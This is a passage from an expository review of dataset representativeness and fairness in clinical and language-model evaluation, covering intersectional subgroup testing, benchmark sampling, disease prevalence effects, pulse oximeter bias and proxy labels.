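Testing a model on combinations of characteristics, known as intersectional evaluation, reduces the counts further. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues did this in *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) for models that predict whether intensive care patients will die. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, with 17,883 stays for training and 4,400 for testing. Patients died in 494 of the test stays. The team divided patients into 30 groups by combining five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance: Medicaid (mainly for people on low incomes), Medicare (mainly for people over 65) and other.

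They compared an ordinary model with four alternatives. One left out the demographic information, another gave training records different weights, and a third rescaled the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranked patients. For the fourth, they randomly cut every combination in the training data to the size of the smallest and retrained the last part of the model on this balanced set. They did not balance the number of deaths, so that they could isolate the effect of demographic balance.

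The model trained with weights had high accuracy, a high AUC and a false-positive rate close to zero. But its median sensitivity was only about 15 to 45 percent across the ethnic groups, compared with about 70 to 96 percent for the other models, so it missed most of the deaths. High accuracy is easy to achieve here, since a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 88.8 percent of the time. The high AUC suggests that the weighted model still ranked patients well, so a lower cut-off than the 50 percent risk used for all the models might have recovered much of the lost sensitivity.

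The balanced model gave fewer false alarms than the ordinary one, with a median false-positive rate of about 18 percent instead of 23 for patients on Medicaid, 23 instead of 31 for those on Medicare, and 18 instead of 23 for the rest. Sensitivity stayed around 80 percent or higher in all three groups.

For Black patients as a whole, the balanced model's sensitivity was 80.5 percent. The table breaks this figure down and gives 95 percent Wilson intervals, which suit small counts.

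| Black patients | Patients | Deaths | Deaths predicted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 472 | 41 | 33 | 80.5% (66 to 90) |
| Women on Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 | 94.4% (74 to 99) |
| Men on Medicare | 81 | 11 | 8 | 72.7% (43 to 90) |
| Women with other insurance | 106 | 5 | 2 | 40.0% (12 to 77) |
| Other three combinations | 172 | 7 | 6 | 85.7% (49 to 97) |

The 40.0 percent figure comes from only five deaths, and it would be 60 percent if the model had predicted one more of them. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the two groups of women (94.4 versus 40.0 percent). That would be fairly strong evidence if researchers had planned the comparison in advance, but it is much weaker for a pair that stands out among many. Al Noman and colleagues accept that the 40 percent is imprecise and use it to illustrate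 how an average can hide differences between groups.

Their evidence on false positives is better, because most patients survived. In the "Other" ethnic category, the overall false positive rate was 28.2 percent, but it was 21.1 percent for women with other insurance and 37.1 percent for women on Medicare, with margins of error of roughly 8 and 9 points. Age may explain part of the difference, since most people on Medicare are over 65. Among White patients, who had by far the most deaths, sensitivity in the four largest combinations ranged only from 68.3 to 78.2 percent.

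Of the 30 combinations, only 17 had five or more deaths, and only one, White men on Medicare, had the 100 events that *Tutorial* recommends. Testing every group also risks false alarms. The three attributes define 71 groups, counting single characteristics, pairs and triples, and if each were tested at the 5 percent level, three or four would appear to differ from the average by chance alone.

Analysts tend to leave out the smallest groups or merge them into a category such as "other", whose members may have little in common, according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for subgroup testing, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics they combine. These limits keep the results readable, but groups below the minimum still go unexamined.

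Structured regression instead lets a small group's estimate draw on data from groups that share some of its characteristics, much like the compromise Nieser and Cochran recommend for treatment effects. Its estimates were much more accurate than separate ones, especially for small groups, and it could give reliable results for groups with fewer than 25 observations. But borrowing information tends to make a group with a truly unusual failure look more like the others than it should. When the model's mistakes could be dangerous, it is safer to use these estimates to decide where to collect more test cases.

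### What population do benchmark questions represent?

The units in a language model benchmark are usually questions or tasks rather than people, and nobody has a census of them. The target population depends on what the developer wants to claim. To show that a model answers 90 percent of its users' questions correctly, the developer can test it on a random sample of the questions users send. A claim that the model is good at mathematical reasoning covers every problem that calls for such reasoning, and that population is much harder to define or sample.

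In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 to study construct validity, the extent to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they recorded how each benchmark's creators chose its items. Many creators used more than one method.

| How creators chose items | Used at least in part | Only method used |
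|---|---|---|
| Targeted: defined a range of tasks and picked items from across it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: filtered a larger set by fixed rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: took data that were easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: defined a range of tasks and drew from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Convenience sampling can make a score misleading even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them would not predict how well it handles problems with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling and say that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one.

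They also found that only 16.0 percent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review's findings are somewhat uncertain because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was only moderate, and because the sample left out benchmarks that AI companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

Targeted sampling is popular, which fits Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's finding that creators of AI datasets mostly aim for coverage. It is a good way to learn how well a model does on each type of task, but the average score describes a real workload only if each type is weighted by its share of that workload.

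In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with American employment. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of American employment. Management accounted for 1.4 percent of the sampled tasks and legal work for 0.3 percent, although the researchers classed most work tasks in both fields as digital. Managers are roughly 7 percent of American employees, so the equivalent of a PPR for management is about 0.2.

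As with patients, the ratio depends on the denominator. Counting workers gives a low-paid job the same weight as a highly paid one, so the team also weighted occupations by their wages. Management was still under-represented. Neither denominator is right for an agent sold only to programmers.

They also measured coverage, which the number of tasks predicted poorly. GDPval, with 220 tasks, touched 47.8 percent of the fields of work in their classification, while WebShop, with 12,251 online shopping tasks, touched 8.7 percent.

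When there is no population to sample from, researchers can check whether different benchmarks for the same ability agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, in a pattern distinguishable from that of scores for other abilities. This check is useful, but it can't detect a gap that all the benchmarks share. If all of them used problems written for people without calculators, their scores could agree closely without testing harder arithmetic.

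### Few patients, many questions

Some benchmarks involve both populations because their questions are about particular people. For *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) wrote 400 questions about the records of 43 patients from MIMIC-IV. The questions test whether an AI system can read a medical chart correctly, for example by recognising that a patient does not have a condition that a relative had. Stinard also built a system, EpiKG, that finds the relevant facts in a patient's records and passes them to a language model.

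The overall score depends on the mix of questions. The language model answered 59.2 percent of questions correctly when it was simply given all of a patient's notes, and 68.5 percent with the best version of EpiKG. Most of the difference came from questions about the patient's current conditions, where the scores were 18 and 70 percent. The two methods were about equal on most other types of question, so doctors who seldom ask about current conditions would notice little difference between them.

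The patients were a convenience sample, 33 of them White and 10 not. With EpiKG, accuracy was 71.7 percent on the 290 questions about White patients and 61.8 percent on the 110 about the others. If every question were independent, the gap of 9.9 points would have a margin of error of about 10.5 points. But each White patient had about nine questions and each of the others about eleven, and a correlation of only 0.1 between answers about the same patient would raise the margin to nearly 15 points.

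Stinard publishes these figures "for transparency, not for drawing subgroup conclusions" and calls the comparison severely underpowered, but treats the gap as a reason to investigate further. Publishing the table is more useful than leaving it out, because other researchers can combine the counts with their own and see what data to collect. With the same number of questions per patient and the same correlation, estimating accuracy for patients who are not White to within 5 points would take about 66 such patients.

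Adding more patients would not correct the benchmark's reference answers, however. Stinard checked 120 of the questions and found that 56 percent had defective reference answers. Many of the errors came from software that treated "history of heart failure" as a past condition, when doctors usually mean the patient still has it. If one group has more long-term illness, its charts may contain more such phrases, and the benchmark would then mark down correct answers about that group more often.

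## Can a model trained on representative data still be unfair?

A model can still be unfair when its dataset has the right proportions and covers every relevant combination of characteristics. The outcome can be more common in some groups than in others, an instrument can work less well on some people, or a label can record something other than what the developer cares about. A model's fairness in one population may not carry over to another. Faulty reference answers can also make a model look worse for one group, however carefully the developer sampled the test cases.

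### Groups with different rates of disease

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model, given unlimited data that perfectly represent the target population, will usually perform differently across groups.

One of their simulations makes a convenient example. Groups A and B are the same size. Half the people in group A have a disease, and a tenth of those in group B. A test result x averages 1 in sick people and −1 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1, and it works the same way in both groups. The correct risk for each person comes from:

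odds of disease = (odds of disease in the person's group) × e^(2x)

A result of 0 therefore means a 50 percent risk for someone in group A and a 10 percent risk for someone in group B. If the model flags everyone whose risk is above 50 percent, it flags people in group A with results above 0 and people in group B with results above 1.1. A model without group information must use the overall disease rate of 30 percent, so it flags results above 0.42 in both groups.

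| | With group information: A | With group information: B | Without: A | Without: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 46% | 72% | 72% |
| Specificity | 84% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| True risk of people scored at 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 21% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 people | 159 | 70 | 180 | 98 |

The model without group information satisfies equalized odds, but its scores are wrong for both groups and it makes more mistakes in both. An auditor who compared only sensitivity and specificity would prefer it. Sick people in group B would also have reason to prefer it, because it finds 72 percent of them instead of 46 percent. However, it also gives their group more than four times as many false alarms.

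The size of the gap depends on the cut-off. A 50 percent cut-off gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, but doctors would normally choose a lower cut-off for a serious disease. At 10 percent, the model with group information has a sensitivity of 98 percent in group A and 84 percent in group B. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups whatever the cut-off, because the model ranks patients equally well within each group.

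The gap is also inevitable only with this test. If a better test gave averages of 2 and −2, sensitivity at the original cut-off would be 98 percent in group A and 93 percent in group B. A developer who finds such a gap can look for more informative measurements, which would help both groups.

### What different causes imply

Pfohl and colleagues classify differences between groups by whether the covariates cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, or the outcome causes the covariates, as a disease causes symptoms. The table gives their four basic settings and what each implies for the best possible model. "Shift" here means a difference between groups within one population.

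| Setting | What differs between groups | Best model without group information | Best model with group information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of covariates | Calibrated; sensitivity can differ | The same |
| Outcome shift | The risk among people with the same covariates | Usually miscalibrated; sensitivity can differ | Calibrated; sensitivity can differ |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Usually miscalibrated; equal sensitivity and specificity | Calibrated; sensitivity can differ |
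| Presentation shift | How the outcome shows itself in the covariates | Usually miscalibrated; sensitivity can differ | Calibrated; sensitivity can differ |

The example above is a case of label shift. Equal sensitivity is guaranteed only in that setting, and only if the model does not use group information. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a good model to be calibrated within each group than to have equal sensitivity across groups. In practice, a model may have group information even if the developer withholds it, because other covariates can reveal group membership. For example, models can often predict a patient's sex or race from a chest X-ray.

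Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to find out what explains a gap in accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 90 percent of people under 65 and 70 percent of older people, whatever their ethnicity. If half the population is over 65, overall accuracy is 80 percent. In an ethnic group where 80 percent of people are over 65, accuracy is 74 percent. The analyst reweights the whole population's records so that older people have 80 percent of the weight, then recalculates overall accuracy. The result is also 74 percent, so age accounts for the entire gap. Any remaining difference would need another explanation.

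This comparison can make a bad model look acceptable. The model might do badly on older people because the training data contained too few of them. More data on older people would then improve results for the ethnic group, even though age "explains" those results. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a poorly fitted model from a difference that would remain even with the best model. They advise using it alongside ordinary subgroup results and choosing what to control for based on knowledge of how the data arose.

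### When selection hides the problem

The comparison between groups can also mislead if some people are less likely to enter the data, and the effect depends on why they are less likely to. If entry depends only on recorded covariates and group membership, the best model that uses group membership remains calibrated in the full population. If entry depends only on the outcome, the model's scores are wrong, but people with the same true risk get the same score in every group. For example, if sick people are twice as likely as healthy people to enter the data, someone with a true risk of 50 percent gets a score of 67 percent, whatever their group.

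The worst case is when a person's chance of entering the data depends on both outcome and group. In another of Pfohl's simulations, healthy people had an 80 percent chance of entering the data, while sick people had a 50 percent chance in one group and a 25 percent chance in the other. For people with a true risk of 50 percent, a model fitted to these data would predict about 38 percent in the first group and 24 percent in the second. Test data from the same source have the same distortion, so the model would look perfectly calibrated in both groups. Weighting each group to a PPR of 1 would not remove the distortion, because it occurs within the groups. Detecting it would require outside knowledge, such as who tends to avoid the hospital when ill.

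Pfohl and colleagues also assume that predicting the recorded outcome accurately is a fair goal. That assumption fails if the records themselves are wrong.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines light through the tissue to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Researchers have known for more than 30 years that it tends to read too high on darker skin. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models that the English health service had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with blood samples taken at the same time, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

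Average readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. Even a difference this small can matter, because patients at home were supposed to seek medical help if their reading was 94 percent or lower. When the true level was 92 percent or below, the share of readings above 94 percent ranged across the five devices from 1.2 to 26.9 percent for patients with lighter skin, and from 7.6 to 62.2 percent for those with darker skin. False alarms were less common on darker skin. The figures could differ for people at home, who are less ill than patients on ventilators.

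An average can hide this kind of failure. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) analysed another set of readings, in which the oximeters agreed acceptably with blood tests overall. But they read at least 90 percent when the true oxygen level was below 90 percent in 18.9 percent of observations of people with dark skin, compared with 6.6 percent for people with light skin.

Oximeter readings go into hospital records, which developers use to train models. Suppose a developer wants to predict which patients will run short of oxygen, and labels a patient as short if a reading falls to 92 percent or below. A patient with darker skin whose true level is 91 may have a reading of 93 and so be labeled as having enough oxygen. Adding more records of such patients will reinforce the model's mistake. If the test labels also come from oximeters, the developer will count the missed cases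 as correct predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that the error also distorts statistics about whole populations.

A model does not always reproduce an error in its labels. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that estimates oxygen levels from a person's breathing, which it can detect with radio signals. The oximeter readings used as the reference were higher on average for Black people than for White people, but the model's estimates for the two groups were more alike. One plausible reason is that skin colour is hard to infer from breathing, so the model could not easily learn an error that depends on it. But confirming that the estimates were also more accurate would require blood samples.

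Another idea is to correct the readings by race, but *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) argues that this will not work. Race is a crude guide to skin tone, and subtracting an average error leaves the random scatter in the readings. Suppose the true oxygen level is 88 percent and a correction has removed the average error in both groups. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 2 points in one group and 3 in the other, about 2 percent of readings in the first group and 9 percent in the second will still be above 92.

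Improving the device is probably the better remedy. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) attributes the bias to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths. Its calculations suggest that single-wavelength sources could greatly reduce the number of missed cases. The FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends how manufacturers should test their devices, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation.

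### Labels that measure the wrong thing

An accurate label can still be a poor substitute for what the developer wants to know. The best-known case is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. It ranked patients by their predicted health-care costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so cost understated Black patients' need.

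Suppose, hypothetically, that spending on Black patients is 70 percent of spending on equally sick White patients, and the program offers help to anyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000. A White patient qualifies when sick enough to need $8,000 of care, but a Black patient has to be as sick as a White patient whose care costs about $11,400, because 70 percent of that is $8,000. If the cost predictions are correct for everyone, the program would still appear calibrated in both groups when tested against actual costs.

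More records from Black patients would only make the program better at predicting the low spending on their care. The error would not average out as records accumulate, as random label noise does, because it consistently understates their need. The remedy is to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic illnesses, though diagnoses also depend on who gets to see a doctor.

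### Habits that a language model brings with it

Associations that a language model learned in earlier training can outweigh the data a user gives it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked four models to choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. Some of the numbers describing each patient differed between two hidden groups but were unrelated to how sick the patients were. Each model also saw 80 examples of patients with their true risk scores.

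Switching the irrelevant numbers to those typical of the other group changed the language models' probability of choosing a patient by about 21 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. For a simple statistical model fitted to the same 80 examples, the average change was zero. The language models seem to have changed their choices partly because they treated higher numbers as signs of greater need. When Wu and Xiao replaced the numbers with categories, the labels "level 1" to "level 4" influenced the models more than arbitrary codes for the same categories, although for one model the difference could have been due to chance.

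The problem was smaller in a test on real hospital records, where changing patients' insurance type and admission source, two fields with no clear order, altered one model's choices by only 0.2 points on average. But when Wu and Xiao made Medicaid a real predictor of risk, the same model changed its choices by 40 points where the correct rule would have changed them by 10. Accuracy did not reliably reveal such errors, so an audit has to examine how much weight a model gives to each field.

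### Judging representativeness by results

Since so many problems escape a check on the data, some researchers would judge representativeness by the model's results. Morales-Forero and colleagues, whose tests of skin-cancer models in Bogotá came up earlier, call this predictive representativity. In its practical form it is a subtraction:

predictive representativity = (score in the subgroup) − (score in the whole population)

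The score can be sensitivity or any other measure that experts choose. A model passes if the difference in scores between groups stays within a limit they set in advance. When a model moves to a new country, the researchers recalculate the difference with patients from that country. They assume that the model works acceptably overall, because a model that performed equally badly for every group would also have a difference of zero.

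The largest gaps are in PPV, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. For ResNet-50, the most accurate of the five models, PPV was 78.0 percent overall, 89.7 percent on lighter skin and 48.4 percent on darker skin. The predictive representativity for darker skin was therefore about −30 points. Morales-Forero and colleagues attribute such gaps to the scarcity of darker skin in the training data.

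A difference in prevalence explains much of this gap more simply. The published rates imply that 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin were malignant, but only 19 of the 58 on darker skin, and lower prevalence by itself reduces PPV. If the same proportion of lesions had been malignant in both groups, ResNet-50's PPV on darker skin would have been about 84 percent, and the gap would have shrunk from 41 points to about 5.

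Sensitivity does not depend on prevalence in this way, but the evidence on it is limited. ResNet-50 found 15 of the 19 malignant lesions on darker skin (79 percent) and 70 of the 79 on lighter skin (89 percent), a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's text says that all five models had lower sensitivity on darker skin, but its table of results shows that MobileNetV2 was an exception, finding 18 of the 19. It is still right to look at results in the new population, but doing so requires the precautions that Pfohl and colleagues recommend and many more patients.

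### The same trait, a different risk

The relationship between a covariate and an outcome can differ between populations. Researchers compared 249,121 participants in All of Us, who joined largely through hospitals and clinics, with participants in a national health survey that selects people at random. After adjustment for age, sex and race or ethnicity, people in All of Us with a cancer diagnosis died at 2.79 times the rate of those without one, compared with 1.24 times in the survey. Hispanic participants had a death rate 24 percent higher than that of White participants in All of Us, but 13 percent lower in the survey.

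Recruitment probably explains part of the cancer result. Volunteers who join through a medical centre are more likely to be under treatment, while the survey counts anyone a doctor has ever diagnosed with cancer, including people cured decades ago. Since the analysis had already adjusted for demographic differences, matching All of Us to the country's demographic proportions would probably not remove the discrepancy. A model trained on these volunteers could therefore overstate the danger for cancer survivors in general.

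The two sources also recorded deaths differently. Among people aged 80 and over, All of Us had 17.5 deaths per 1,000 people per year and the survey had 93.0, which suggests that hospital records missed many deaths. The link between income and mortality, however, was almost the same in both.

### Does fairness carry over to another hospital?

In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) tested whether balancing the training data helps small groups when a model is used in a new setting. They trained models to predict which heart-failure patients would die in hospital, using records from Boston or from Stanford in 2016–2019, and tested them on Stanford patients from 2021–2024. Asian patients accounted for 2.4 percent of hospital stays in the Boston data and 14.6 percent in the later Stanford data, a PPR of 0.16.

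None of four methods for making the racial and ethnic groups count equally consistently improved the AUC within groups, and some made it worse. The methods were giving small groups more weight, repeating their records, and generating artificial records with two different programs. Sensitivity rose by up to 15 points for some groups with one type of model, but the gains depended on the method and the cut-off. The smallest group in the Boston data had 45 hospital stays, against 29,614 for White patients, so equal numbers would require about 658 versions of each of its records.

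The study also shows that equal performance across groups can mean little. At the cut-off Kumar and Rose used, an established formula for predicting these deaths had a sensitivity of 0 percent in every group, meaning it identified none of the patients who died. Its accuracy was still 93 to 96 percent because few patients died. The formula also gives a Black patient a lower risk than a non-Black patient with identical test results. Group information can improve calibration, as in Pfohl's analysis, but here it could also reduce the attention that a sick Black patient gets.

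### Representation as a political matter

Some critics think datasets are the wrong place to start. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that representation should be "infrastructure, not a checklist". It discusses models that companies in rich countries export to poorer ones. In its view, even if the training data is balanced, a population is not represented if its institutions cannot inspect, retrain or withdraw the model, or if the people the model affects cannot appeal against its decisions.

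One example is the fingerprint check that people in India have to pass to collect subsidised food. It often fails for manual workers and the elderly, whose fingerprints have worn away, and poor internet connections in rural areas add to the failures. Better sampling might improve the scanner a little, but it cannot restore a missing fingerprint. Families that fail the check need another way to prove who they are. In Colombia, an algorithm scores households for social programmes, and critics object that there is no clear way to appeal against a score.

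The opinion article describes problems that no ratio could detect, but it offers little evidence on how much appeals or local control would reduce errors. Its conditions for deployment could also keep useful tools out of places that lack regulators and monitoring systems. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues see a similar danger in withholding models from groups for whom the models work badly. They say the lasting solution is to include those groups in development and governance from the start.

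Under-representation can still do harm. Wang and colleagues call equity in data an essential first step that does not guarantee equitable decisions. They note that genetic results from mostly European participants may not apply well to other populations, even with the most sophisticated methods for transferring them. Pfohl and colleagues found a milder case when they used Californian census data to predict who earned over $50,000. The scores for their smallest group remained miscalibrated even after they gave the model information about race and ethnicity. Training a separate model for each group reduced the problem, and they suspect that the smallest group had been too small a part of the shared training data. In Kumar and Rose's simulations, giving more weight to an under-represented group improved predictions for it when its outcomes followed a different pattern from everyone else's.

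Researchers also need enough people from a group to discover that an instrument fails for that group. Martin and colleagues deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a proportional sample would have included. Of the 737 patients whose ethnicity they knew, 177 were Black. About 4 percent of people in England are Black, so a proportional sample of that size would have had about 30.
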